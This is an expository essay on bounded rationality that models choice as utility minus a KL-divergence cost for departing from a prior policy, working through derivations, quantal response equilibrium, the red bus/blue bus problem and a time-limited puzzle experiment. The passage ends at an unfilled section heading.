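# Divergence from a prior policy as a cost of deciding: how defaults encode heuristics, habits and biases in bounded agents

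## The model: utility minus the cost of leaving a prior policy

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose when time, memory, energy and computing power are scarce. Classical decision theory describes an agent who always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however long that action takes to find. Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that real decision-makers search only until they find an option that is good enough. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that would probably be eaten by a predator before it finished comparing every escape route.

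Theorists have formalised Simon's objection in several ways and disagree over how much of the classical theory to keep. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) reviews the main schools. Some theorists subtract the cost of computing from the utility and maximise what remains, while others look for the best program that a machine of limited power can run. The heuristics school, whose best-known figure is the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, would replace general principles of optimality with a collection of heuristics, which are simple rules for choosing that ignore some of the available information.

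In one model, the agent maximises utility minus a cost for any departure from a prior policy. That policy can be a heuristic, a habit or a memory of what worked last time. If departing costs more than the utility it would add, the agent stays close to the prior policy, and its mistakes are systematically biased towards it.

### Policies, priors and divergence

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions, A or B. A *policy*, written p, is the set of probabilities with which the agent takes each action. Always taking A is one policy, and choosing by a fair coin toss is another. The *prior policy*, written q, is the policy the agent would follow if it deliberated no further. In the running example, q gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8.

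*Utility*, written U, measures how good an action is for the agent. Let U be 1 for A and 0 for B, so that the prior favors the action with lower utility. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) lists several things U can stand for: a score that an experimenter stipulates, offspring in an evolutionary model, pleasure, the preferences a person reveals by choosing, or how good the result is all things considered. The mathematics is the same for all of them, but we can call B a mistake only after settling in which of these senses A is better.

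*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. It is the average of −log p under p. With natural logarithms, the fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 and the prior in the example has 0.50. Any policy that always takes the same action has zero entropy, whether that action is A or B.

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* of p from q avoids this problem. It is the average under p of log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two policies agree. With a prior of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, "always B" has a divergence of 0.22 and "always A" has one of 1.61, about seven times as much. The fair coin also has a divergence of 0.22, so for this agent, always choosing its favoured action is exactly as far from the prior as choosing each action half the time.

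Here q is a distribution over the agent's own actions, though the word "prior" makes it easy to mistake for a belief about the world, since in statistics a prior is a belief held before seeing the data. The agent in the example may know that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Its 0.8 on B describes how it tends to act, not how much it expects B to be worth. Ortega and Braun therefore distinguish two uses of the formula. When it is applied to actions, the starting distribution contains choice probabilities. When it is applied to observations, the distribution contains beliefs, which hopes and fears then distort. Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs*, write of "prior beliefs" even where the distribution in their formula ranges over actions. A prior policy can come from a belief, and Ortega and colleagues suggest that q might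 hold the probability of each option being the best one. But the model doesn't require this, and q could equally come from a habit the agent knows to be useless.

### The objective and its solution

The agent picks the policy p that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

F(p) = Σ p(a) U(a) − T Σ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) )

The first sum is expected utility and the second is the KL divergence of p from q. The *temperature* T, a name that comes from physics, is the price in utility of one unit of divergence. (The literature often works with its inverse, under the letters α or β, and calls that the degree of rationality or the resource parameter.)

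One can read the second term as a running account. Each time the agent takes action a, it pays T log(p(a)/q(a)), which is positive if it now takes a more often than its prior would and negative, a refund, if it takes a less often. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* gives the same reading for a controller who announces a price for each possible next state, then pays or collects the price of the state that occurs. Suppose that T = 1, A and B are the only actions, and the agent raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.4. It then pays 0.69 whenever it takes A and gets back 0.29 whenever it takes B, for an average cost of 0.10 per decision.

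To find the best policy, add a Lagrange multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to each p(a), and set the result to zero:

U(a) − T log( p(a)/q(a) ) − T − μ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives

log( p(a)/q(a) ) = U(a)/T − (1 + μ/T)

The last bracket is the same for every action. Exponentiating both sides therefore gives p(a) as q(a) exp(U(a)/T) times a constant, and since the probabilities sum to one, the constant must be 1/Z:

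p(a) = q(a) exp( U(a)/T ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(b) exp( U(b)/T )

This solution, written p*, is the unique maximum because the divergence is strictly convex in p. The maximum value of F is T log Z, and any other policy p falls short of it by T times the divergence of p from p*. If the prior is uniform, q cancels and the solution reduces to the softmax, or logit, rule.

In the example at T = 1, action A gets a weight of 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 and action B a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. A's share of the total is 0.40. At other temperatures the agent does as follows:

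| T | Probability of A | Divergence from prior | Cost paid | Utility minus cost | Probability of A, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

At the two higher temperatures, the agent takes the worse action more often than the better one. With a uniform prior, its choices would still be noisy, but it would take the better action more often at every temperature.

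The same policies solve a second problem, in which the agent maximises expected utility with no penalty for divergence, but the divergence of p from q can be at most C. With a multiplier on this cap, the first-order condition is the one above with the multiplier in place of T. Temperature is then the shadow price of the cap, the rate at which expected utility rises as the cap is loosened. In the example, a cap of 0.11 gives the policy for T = 1, and a cap of 0.47 gives the policy for T = 0.5. A cap above 1.61 does not bind, because the divergence of "always A" from q is 1.61. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, use this second form for their sequential version of the model, with one cap for the agent's action and another for the environment's response.

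The two forms predict different behavior when both utilities are multiplied by ten. An agent with T fixed at 1 now deliberates more and takes A more than 999 times in 1,000. An agent with a fixed cap has no more capacity than before and still takes A 40 times in 100. Whether people think harder when more money is at stake is therefore evidence about which form describes them, but choices at a single level of stakes cannot distinguish the two.

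### Why this penalty, and how an agent could act on it

Many other penalties would keep an agent near its prior, but Ortega and colleagues argue for the KL divergence from three requirements on the cost of narrowing a set of possibilities to a smaller one. The cost must depend continuously on the probability of the smaller set given the larger, be the same in total whether the narrowing takes one step or two, and rise as that probability falls. Only the negative logarithm of the probability, times a positive constant, meets all three. They then treat deliberation as a narrowing from a state of mind that produces q to one that produces p, and split its total cost into the average cost of the individual actions and a remainder, which is the KL divergence times the same constant. Replacing each action's cost with the negative of its utility gives the objective above. Ortega (2024), in *Why does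 every choice come with an entropy tax?*, repeats the argument in a few lines and calls the remainder a "choice tax".

The result depends mostly on the first requirement, that cost depends on probabilities alone. This implies that doubling the chance of an action from 0.2 to 0.4 costs the same whether the action is pressing a different key or working through a page of algebra. That may be a fair approximation when the actions are much alike, as they are in many laboratory tasks. But it is a strong assumption in general, and the axioms assume it without justifying it.

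An old worry about theories of this type is that an agent weighing the cost of thinking against its benefit has a harder problem to solve than one that only maximises utility. Counting the cost of solving that problem makes it harder still. Ortega and Braun answer that the agent just searches until its resources run out, without solving this problem, and that the optimisation is an observer's description of the result.

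A sampling procedure shows how this could work. The agent draws an action at random from q and accepts it with probability exp((U(a) − U*)/T), where U* is the highest available utility. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example at T = 1, the agent always accepts A when it draws A, and accepts B 37% of the time when it draws B. Each draw thus has a 0.20 chance of ending the search with A and a 0.29 chance of ending it with B, so the search ends with A with probability 0.40, as the formula requires. The search takes two draws on average. At T = 0.25 the agent accepts B less often and needs 4.7 draws on average. The agent never computes Z, compares A with B or consults its own limits. It does need to know U* or use a larger number in its place, which gives the same probabilities but takes more draws. Ortega and colleagues prove the procedure correct only when the number is at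 least U*. With a smaller number, the agent accepts mediocre options too often.

### Intercept and slope

Divide the solution for one action by the solution for another, and Z drops out. In logarithms:

log( p(a)/p(b) ) = log( q(a)/q(b) ) + ( U(a) − U(b) )/T

The log-odds of choosing a over b equal the log-odds under the prior, plus the difference in utility divided by the temperature. A plot of the log-odds of choice against the difference in utility is therefore a straight line, whose intercept is the log-odds under the prior and whose slope is one over the temperature.

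In the example, the intercept is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. At T = 1, therefore, A must be better than B by 1.39 for the agent to choose them equally often, and A's actual lead of 1 is too small. The required lead is 2.77 at T = 2 and 0.35 at T = 0.25. If the lead stays at 1, lowering the temperature to 0.72 makes the agent choose A and B equally often.

The prior enters additively, so it can also be treated as an adjustment of T log q(a) to the utility of each action. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) makes the same observation about a related model, in which acquiring information about the payoffs reduces the agent's utility. That agent follows an ordinary logit rule, but with each option's payoff shifted by the logarithm of the average probability of choosing it.

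The model's form is convenient for calculation, but it makes an agent's prior and utilities hard to infer from its choices. Suppose an observer sees the agent take A 40 times in 100 and knows that T is 1. The figure could be explained by a prior of 0.2 on A with a utility lead of 1 for A, a uniform prior with a preference of 0.39 for B, or a prior of 0.4 on A with no preference. Ortega and colleagues concede the general point in a footnote, where they note that one can construct an objective that any given policy optimises. To tell the three explanations apart, the observer has to vary the utilities and check that the intercept stays the same, or find the prior q from a source other than the choices it is supposed to explain.

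The formula for p has the same form as Bayes' rule, with q(a) as the prior probability, exp(U(a)/T) as the likelihood and Z as the normalising constant. The agent's prior odds on A are 1 to 4. At T = 1, A's utility lead of 1 multiplies these odds by 2.72, giving 0.68 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.40. At T = 0.5, the same lead multiplies the odds by 7.39. Utility therefore changes the policy as evidence changes a belief, and the temperature sets the strength of that evidence. The similarity is only formal, because the agent has observed nothing and its "posterior" is a policy rather than a belief.

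As T goes to zero, departures from the prior carry no penalty and all the probability moves to the action with the highest utility. As T grows without limit, utility stops mattering and p becomes q. Over the same range, the value of the whole decision, T log Z, falls from the highest available utility (1 in the example) to the average utility of acting on the prior (0.2). Ortega and colleagues write the limit as T goes to zero as an even split among the best actions, but the log-odds formula gives that result only if the prior is also even among them. When two actions have equal utility, the formula's second term is zero, so the agent divides its choices between them as q does at every temperature. The agent therefore still follows its habits when choosing between equally good actions, even if deliberation carries no penalty.

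An action with zero prior probability keeps zero probability however large its utility, because the formula multiplies by q(a). Any policy that did include the action would have an infinite divergence from the prior. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) treats this as an advantage, since it stops the controller from jumping straight to the goal or making other physically impossible moves. Applied to a person, it means that an option that never comes to mind is never taken. An action with a very small prior probability can still become likely. If A started at 0.001 instead of 0.2, the agent would still reach even odds at a temperature of about 0.14. Conversely, at any temperature above zero, every action the prior allows keeps some probability, so the agent still makes each of its possible mistakes now and then.

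### Where the model came from

Game theorists developed this kind of model first, using what they call control costs. The agent chooses a probability distribution over its actions instead of a single action, and a more precise distribution has a higher control cost. In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, Mattsson and Weibull (2000) model a decision-maker who has to make an effort to avoid mistakes when carrying out an intention, and who subtracts the disutility of that effort from the utility of the outcome. Their axioms single out a disutility function that leads to the logit rule. The published article, *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality* (2002), presents the result as a foundation for game-theoretic models in which players choose by that rule.

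*Logit price dynamics* (Costain and Nakov, 2012) uses control costs to explain why shops change their prices so seldom. Costain and Nakov trace the entropy version of the argument to work by Dale Stahl in 1990. Firms in their fitted model spend about 0.9% of revenue on deciding and lose another 0.5% through suboptimal decisions. They distinguish this approach from Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, in which agents pay for information about a state of the world they cannot see. Under control costs, the firm knows the true state, but choosing well is still costly.

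Todorov arrived at the same penalty in 2006 through engineering, without aiming for a theory of deliberation. In place of a prior policy, he used a system's passive dynamics, meaning how it behaves when nobody steers it, such as a random walk over a grid. A controller can change the transition probabilities freely but incurs a cost equal to the KL divergence from the passive dynamics. This cost was attractive because it simplifies computation. The best transition probabilities have a closed form, and a change of variables makes the equation for the value of each state linear, which it generally is not. The smallest illustration in Todorov's later paper is a fair coin for which heads has a cost of 1 and tails a cost of 0. The controller could rule out heads, but the best bias leaves heads with a probability of 0.27. The probability of tails, 0.73, is the uniform-prior entry for T = 1 in the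 table above.

Ortega and Braun reinterpreted Todorov's passive dynamics as an agent's habitual way of choosing. Their 2011 paper measures the cost from an "initial default policy" and argues for this cost by analogy with the work needed to compress a gas. Their 2012 paper, published in final form in 2013, attributes randomness to the agent's own limits, which would produce it even in a fully deterministic world, whereas Todorov attributes it to the system under control. They also present the prior as their advance on earlier models of noisy players, which in effect assumed a uniform prior.

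Use of the KL penalty has since spread. In *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025), for example, a shopper incurs this penalty for departing from a given distribution that reflects how common each product characteristic is on the market. In 2015, looking back on roughly a decade of research, Ortega and colleagues wrote that the approach had not yet won wide acceptance, partly because there was no consensus on how to interpret its quantities.

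## The red bus and the blue bus: what a non-uniform prior adds to the entropy model

A uniform prior, which reduces the solution to the softmax rule, also simplifies the cost. Suppose there are n actions and q gives each of them a probability of 1/n. The KL divergence is then

Σ p(a) log( p(a)/(1/n) ) = Σ p(a) log p(a) + log n = log n − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of p. (The term log n comes out of the sum because the probabilities add up to one.) Expected utility minus T times this divergence equals expected utility plus T times entropy, minus T log n. The last term is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. An agent that pays to leave a uniform prior therefore makes the same choices as an agent that earns a bonus for spreading its choices evenly, which is the agent of the entropy model.

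For a non-uniform prior, the divergence is −Σ p(a) log q(a) − H(p). The first term is large when the policy favours actions that the prior makes rare, and it is the only thing a non-uniform prior adds to the entropy model. The entropy model assigns a cost of 0.69T to both "always A" and "always B", whereas the prior in the running example makes the cost much higher for "always A" than for "always B".

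### Quantal response equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) replaces the best replies with noisy ones. Players choose according to relative expected utility and assume that everyone else does too. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is the noisy reply to the rest. In the logit version, a player takes each action with probability proportional to exp(expected utility/T). This is the softmax rule, although McKelvey and Palfrey attribute the noise to random errors, not to a cost of deliberating. As the noise vanishes, the equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria.

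A variant of matching pennies shows how the noise changes play. Row picks Up or Down while Column picks Left or Right. Row wins 1 at Up-Left or Down-Right and loses 1 otherwise, and Column's payoffs are the reverse. If Row's prize at Up-Left rises from 1 to 9 and Column's payoffs stay the same, Row still plays Up half the time in the Nash equilibrium, because Row's mixture has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right. Column plays Left 1/6 of the time instead of 1/2. In the logit equilibrium at T = 1, Row plays Up 76% of the time and Column plays Left 26% of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that a larger prize makes Row play Up more often under a wide class of noisy replies, and cite several laboratory experiments that agree.

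Players in these models make mistakes that lose little payoff more often than mistakes that lose a lot. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes this as replacing best responses with "better responses". The 2005 paper calls a noisy reply regular if it meets four conditions: every action has some probability, probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs, raising an action's payoff raises its probability, and a better action is always more likely than a worse one. Equally good actions are therefore equally likely, so no action has an advantage apart from its payoff.

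An agent with a non-uniform prior can meet the first three conditions and fail the fourth. The agent in the running example does this when it takes the better action, A, only 40% of the time. Goeree and colleagues regard such a reversal as a weak form of "anti-rationality", and in 2005 they knew of no systematic evidence for it. The label doesn't fit this agent well, since it responds to payoffs in the right direction and would choose A often enough to meet the fourth condition if A's payoff advantage were larger.

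There was a good reason to exclude reversals. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a quantal response model with no restrictions on its errors can fit any behaviour in any game. Letting the modeller choose the prior freely brings back much the same problem.

### One bus or two

The economist Gérard Debreu raised a problem with the uniform prior in 1960. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between driving and taking a blue bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour, which the traveller doesn't care about. The three options are equally good, so a uniform prior gives each a probability of 1/3, and adding a duplicate bus reduces the probability of driving from 1/2 to 1/3.

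A prior of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus restores the original figure. It also works when the options differ in utility. If the car's utility is 1 higher than either bus's and T = 1, the traveller drives 73% of the time when there is one bus. Adding the second bus lowers this to 58% under a uniform prior, but leaves it at 73% under the prior of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a version of this problem in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good replies. Ten are paraphrases of one another, and the eleventh has a different meaning. The softmax rule assigns a combined 91% of the probability to the paraphrases and 9% to the distinct reply. A prior of 1/2 on the distinct reply and 1/20 on each paraphrase would divide the probability equally between the two meanings.

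A uniform prior is therefore uniform only over a particular list. Someone has to decide whether the list contains vehicles, colours or means of transport, and the entropy model gives more probability to whatever the list repeats. When actions are continuous, the choice of units has the same effect. A cyclist, for example, has to cover 20 km at a speed between 10 and 20 km/h. A uniform prior over speeds gives a probability of 1/2 to riding faster than 15 km/h. A uniform prior over journey times, which run from 60 to 120 minutes, gives the same rides a probability of 1/3. For this reason, Pitis counts the reference measure on a continuous action space as an extra input to the model.

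### Does a prior avoid the problem?

Economists usually trace the bus result to a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). A choice rule has this property if the ratio between the probabilities of two options is the same in every menu that contains both. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the logit rule from it in 1959. Evans and Prokopenko, who describe IIA this way and work through the bus example, claim that a model with prior probabilities "manages to avoid" IIA.

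With fixed prior weights, this is wrong. The log-odds of two actions depend only on their prior odds, their utilities and the temperature, so a third option cannot affect them. Removing an option from the menu and rescaling the remaining weights leaves q(a)/q(b) as it was. For the indifferent traveller, the possibilities are:

| Menu | Prior weights | Probability of car | Ratio of car to blue bus |
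|---|---|---|---|
| Car, blue bus | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Car, blue bus, red bus | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Car, blue bus, red bus | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Car, blue bus (red bus withdrawn, weights rescaled) | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

Prior weights of 1/2 on the car and 1/4 on each bus give the intuitive answer for three options, but if the red bus breaks down, the same traveller drives 2/3 of the time. To drive half the time in both situations, the traveller needs a new prior whenever the menu changes. Solving Debreu's problem therefore depends on knowing that the two buses are the same, and that knowledge has to come from outside the formula.

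Pitis calls the log-odds formula for a non-uniform prior a generalised IIA and observes that it is Luce's axiom, with q(a) exp(U(a)/T) as the strength of option a.

Evans and Prokopenko support their claim with a formula from the theory of rational inattention, where IIA can fail. Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* studies an agent that gives up some utility to learn what its options are worth. The weights in the formula are the agent's own average choice probabilities, which it optimises for each problem. Matějka and McKay prove that if the agent knows in advance that two options always have the same payoff, adding the second leaves the probability of every other option unchanged. The theorem fixes the total probability of the two buses but not how the agent divides it between them. They also note that a version of IIA holds as long as the agent's beliefs about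 payoffs stay fixed. Evans and Prokopenko's model takes the prior as given, so this solution doesn't carry over to it.

Even with the right weights, the model predicts badly when one of the similar options changes. If the red bus becomes faster and gains 1 in utility, then at T = 1 the traveller with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 drives 35% of the time, takes the blue bus 17% and the red bus 48%. The car and the blue bus lose the same proportion of their probability, though one would expect the red bus to draw mainly from the blue bus. Pitis recommends a *nested logit* for such cases, in which the agent chooses a group of similar options and then an option within the group, with a separate temperature for each step. With equal temperatures, this is the ordinary softmax rule. Lowering the temperature within groups makes a group's size matter less. With ten paraphrases and a within-group temperature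 half the between-group one, the paraphrases get 76% of the probability instead of 91%. As the within-group temperature approaches zero, their share approaches half, and the traveller stops taking the slower bus.

Because IIA still holds under a fixed prior, the prior can be measured from choices. Matějka and McKay give two conditions on choices that, with at least three actions in use, hold exactly when some fixed set of weights and utilities fits the data. Suppose an experimenter offers several buttons and varies the prize attached to each. The first condition is that if the prizes on two buttons stay the same, the ratio of their choice probabilities doesn't depend on the prizes on the other buttons. The second is that if two buttons carry the same prize, that ratio is the same whether the prize is a mug or a pen. Utility cancels in the second case, so the ratio is q(a)/q(b). If a subject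 presses the left button twice as often as the right for identical mugs, but equally often for identical pens, the model can't fit those choices with a fixed prior over buttons.

### Axioms for the softmax rule

Pitis's main aim is to justify the softmax rule, which reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards) uses by default. The usual arguments cite its convenience or robustness, and Pitis wants axioms from which it follows. There are four:

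- *Expected utility.* The agent ranks gambles by their expected utility when nature, rather than the agent, decides the outcome.
- *Dynamic consistency.* If two plans begin with the same action, the agent prefers the one whose continuation has the higher expected value.
- *IIA.* The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their utilities. In addition, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
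- *Monotonicity.* A better action is more likely than a worse one, and improving an action never makes the menu less valuable.

With at least three actions, an agent satisfies these axioms only if it follows the softmax rule at some positive temperature T and values a menu at expected utility plus T times entropy. The softmax rule follows from the ratios of choice probabilities. The ratio of A to B times the ratio of B to C must equal the ratio of A to C, so if each ratio is a function of a utility difference, that function must turn sums into products. The only increasing functions that do so are exponentials. With two actions there is no such chain of ratios, and many other rules also satisfy the axioms.

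Pitis shows that removing an action chosen with probability p lowers the agent's value by −T log(1 − p). For a choice at T = 1 between A, worth 1, and B, worth 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Removing A would lower the value by 1.31 and removing B would lower it by 0.31, so even the worse action adds value. Pitis interprets the entropy bonus as the value of being able to choose, but concedes that the axioms assume this value without explaining it. Pitis also acknowledges that the condition linking probability to lost value is strong and that the result depends heavily on it.

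If the same behaviour is explained by a cost of deviating from a uniform prior, a menu's value falls by T log n. The menu of A and B is then worth 0.62, less than the 1 the agent would get from A alone. Adding B lowers the value because avoiding B means deviating from the prior. Pitis notes that this way of valuing menus breaks the second half of the IIA axiom. The theorem therefore supports the choices that a uniform prior produces, but not the explanation that they come from a cost of deviation.

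Pitis offers IIA as a rule for designing agents, not as a description of people, but some reasonable procedures violate it. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent draws a possible value for each action from its beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose A is equally likely to be worth 2 or 5, and B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The agent chooses A three times as often as B. If we add an action C that is certainly worth 3, the agent chooses A only twice as often as B, because C now has the highest draw in one of the three cases where A used to.

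Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, derive the logit form for games without using IIA. In a game, a new action for one player can change how the opponent plays, and so change the relative worth of the first player's old actions. Their central axiom requires that when a player takes part in several unrelated games at once, playing each game separately is one acceptable solution of the combination. They also assume that an action with a higher expected payoff is never less likely to be chosen than one with a lower payoff, and that the players' names don't matter. Any theory that meets these requirements predicts either only Nash equilibria or only logit quantal response equilibria with a single temperature.

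The argument uses three choices between two options, in which the better option leads by x, by y and by x + y. Taking the better option in the first two and the worse one in the third gives the same total payoff as doing the reverse. If equal payoffs imply equal probabilities, the log-odds for a lead of x + y must be the sum of the log-odds for x and for y. The log-odds are then proportional to the lead, with no intercept. An agent whose prior favours one option has an intercept, which would count twice on one side of the equation and once on the other. Such an agent could still play each game separately, provided its prior treats the games as independent, but it violates the axiom that which action is more likely depends only on payoffs. Both sets of axioms thus assume that agents have no bias towards particular actions. Whether this holds for people is an empirical question.

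### Utility scale and temperature

Utility appears in the choice formula only as U/T, so multiplying every utility and the temperature by ten doesn't change the agent's behavior. With a prior of 0.2 on A, a lead of 10 at T = 10 gives the same 40% chance of choosing A as a lead of 1 at T = 1. An observer can therefore infer only the ratio of the utility scale to the temperature from the agent's choices. If the agent responds strongly to payoffs, the observer can't tell whether it finds deliberation easy or cares a great deal about the outcome. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of utility.

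Experimenters usually fix the scale of utility by setting it equal to the money at stake, which puts the temperature in dollars. A temperature of 0.50 dollars is then the same as 50 cents, and comparing two people's temperatures requires assuming that they value a dollar equally. The choice of scale doesn't affect the prior odds, which have no units, but it does affect how much extra utility an action needs to overcome an unfavourable prior.

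Once the scale is fixed, we can test whether one temperature describes a person's choices at different stakes. Goeree and colleagues cite experiments by Laury and Holt in which payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred and choices became no less variable. This result favours a fixed cap on divergence over a constant temperature in dollars, although it could also arise because utility rises more slowly than money. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected a constant temperature across games in another experiment, cited by Sandomirskiy and colleagues. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with a wider family of divergences and shows how an observer can recover an agent's cost function from its responses to scaled losses.

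## Puzzles under a time limit: falling back on learned choices

An experimenter who shortens the time for a decision should raise the temperature T and leave the prior policy alone. In the log-odds formula, T sets only the slope and the prior sets only the intercept. A plot of the log-odds against the difference in utility should therefore become flatter under a shorter limit but cross the vertical axis at the same point. Suppose the agent with a prior of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B has T = 0.5 when it has plenty of time and T = 1 when it has little. If A is better by 1, the shorter limit cuts A's share of the choices from 65% to 40%. If A and B are equally good, the agent takes A 20% of the time under either limit. (At a given T, larger rewards widen the difference in utility and so move choices along the same line without changing its slope. The same should hold for errors in the Stroop task,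 in which people name the ink colour of a printed colour word.)

### The puzzle experiment

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, recruited 30 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles arranged in a ring. The subject had to choose colours for three circles in the centre so that every patch matched the centre in at least one position. Only one of the eight possible colourings solved the puzzle. Each patch encoded a logical condition, such as "the first circle is black or the third is white". Ortega and Stocker wanted a task in which subjects had to compute the answer rather than estimate it from what they saw.

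Subjects began with 90 training trials of 10 seconds each. These used four puzzles, some more often than others, with the patches in a new order each time. The 285 test trials lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. Subjects did not know the length in advance, so they could not plan a quick strategy for a short trial. A cue appeared one second before the end of each trial, which in the shortest trials was only a quarter of a second after the start. One test trial in 19 used a new, fifth puzzle, which was the most frequent training puzzle with black and white swapped.

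Ortega and Stocker modelled each subject's choices using a prior, a set of utilities for each puzzle and a temperature for each duration, shared by all puzzles. They estimated the prior by pooling all the subject's test choices and counting how often each of the eight colourings occurred. They then searched for the utilities and temperatures that brought the model's probabilities closest to the observed frequencies. A puzzle's utilities had to stay the same at every duration, so only the temperature could change with the time limit.

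The observed choices diverged from the fitted ones by 0.035 bits on average. (One bit is 0.69 in the natural-log units used so far.) With a uniform prior, the error rose to 0.050 bits. At a single duration, the softmax rule can reproduce the effect of any prior by adding T log q(a) to the utility of each action, but it can't do so at three durations at once, because the adjustment would have to change with T while the utilities stay fixed. The better fit therefore suggests that part of the subjects' preference for certain colourings did not weaken along with the slope. As time ran short, their choices moved towards the pooled pattern rather than towards an even split among the eight colourings.

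That pattern largely followed the frequencies of the correct answers. Compared with those frequencies, subjects slightly overused the solution to the most common puzzle and the solution with all three circles the same colour. The value of 1/T rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the time.

For the four trained puzzles, the correct colouring had the highest fitted utility. For the untrained puzzle, the utilities were fairly flat and varied between subjects, so the model's choices stayed near the prior even at 5 seconds. Solving this puzzle counted as much as solving any other, so "utility" here measures what a subject had learned to do with a particular display as well as how much the subject valued a correct answer. Ortega and Stocker think training probably taught people to recognise visual features that identified the solution. If so, subjects used the extra seconds more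 to recognise these features than to work out the logic.

### Did the intercept stay the same?

Ortega and Stocker assumed a constant intercept without testing it. They used one prior for all three durations, which they estimated by pooling the same choices that the model had to explain. Pooling always produces some distribution, whether or not the subject falls back on it. For example, someone who solved every puzzle at every duration would have a pooled prior equal to the frequencies of the solutions. One could test the prediction by estimating a separate prior for each duration and checking whether the three agree.

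A trial counted as a success only if the colouring matched all six patches, so all seven wrong colourings of a puzzle were equally bad. If utility means success, subjects should choose among the wrong colourings in proportion to their prior probabilities at every duration. But the fitted utilities of wrong colourings were not equal. The solution to the most common puzzle had an especially low utility on puzzles where it was wrong. Subjects may have learned to avoid a familiar mistake, or the pooled prior may exaggerate their tendency to make it, because it includes all the trials in which that answer was right.

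Ortega and Stocker fitted only one alternative to the KL model, the softmax rule. Subjects might instead answer correctly when they finish in time and otherwise guess from a habitual distribution. Their choices would then also move towards that distribution as the time limit tightened. This guessing account differs most from the KL model when the correct answer is unusual. If the correct answer's utility is 1 higher than that of each other answer and T = 1/3, the KL model predicts that a subject solves 93% of puzzles whose answer has a prior of 0.4, but only 69% when the prior is 0.1. A subject who guesses when time runs out, and who also solves 93% of the first group, would solve 90% of the second. Because the fit let utilities vary between puzzles, it could hide much of this difference.

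Research on perception has measured something close to an intercept and a slope at different response times. Dekel and Sagi (2020), in *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination*, showed seven observers a striped patch for 50 milliseconds and asked which way it tilted. Clockwise patches made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the trials in a block. Among the faster half of the responses, increasing the share of clockwise patches from 25% to 75% raised the probability of answering "clockwise" by about 0.3, averaged over the two tilts, but it had no effect among the slower half. The observers' ability to tell the tilts apart hardly changed with response time, and the same pattern appeared in an online replication with 50 people.

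The intercept shrank while the slope stayed about the same, which is the reverse of what the KL model predicts. But the observers chose when to respond, so the slow responses may come from trials that differed in other ways. The patch also disappeared after 50 milliseconds, so waiting gave them no further view of it. The result therefore casts some doubt on the prediction of a constant intercept but doesn't refute it.

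Dekel and Sagi explain their result with a *drift diffusion model*, in which the observer adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two bounds. An expectation moves the starting point towards one bound. Fast responses mostly end at the nearer bound, while in slow ones the accumulated noise outweighs the starting point. This model gives a different prediction for imposed time limits. If there are no bounds and the observer answers according to the sign of the total, quadrupling the time doubles the effect of the evidence and halves the effect of the starting point, both relative to the noise, so the slope would rise and the intercept would fall. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, conclude from behaviour and brain recordings that expectations change the speed at which evidence builds up rather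 than the starting point. In that case the bias would grow with time. An experiment with imposed limits and known payoffs could show whether the intercept stays constant, falls or rises.

### Reaching for a target

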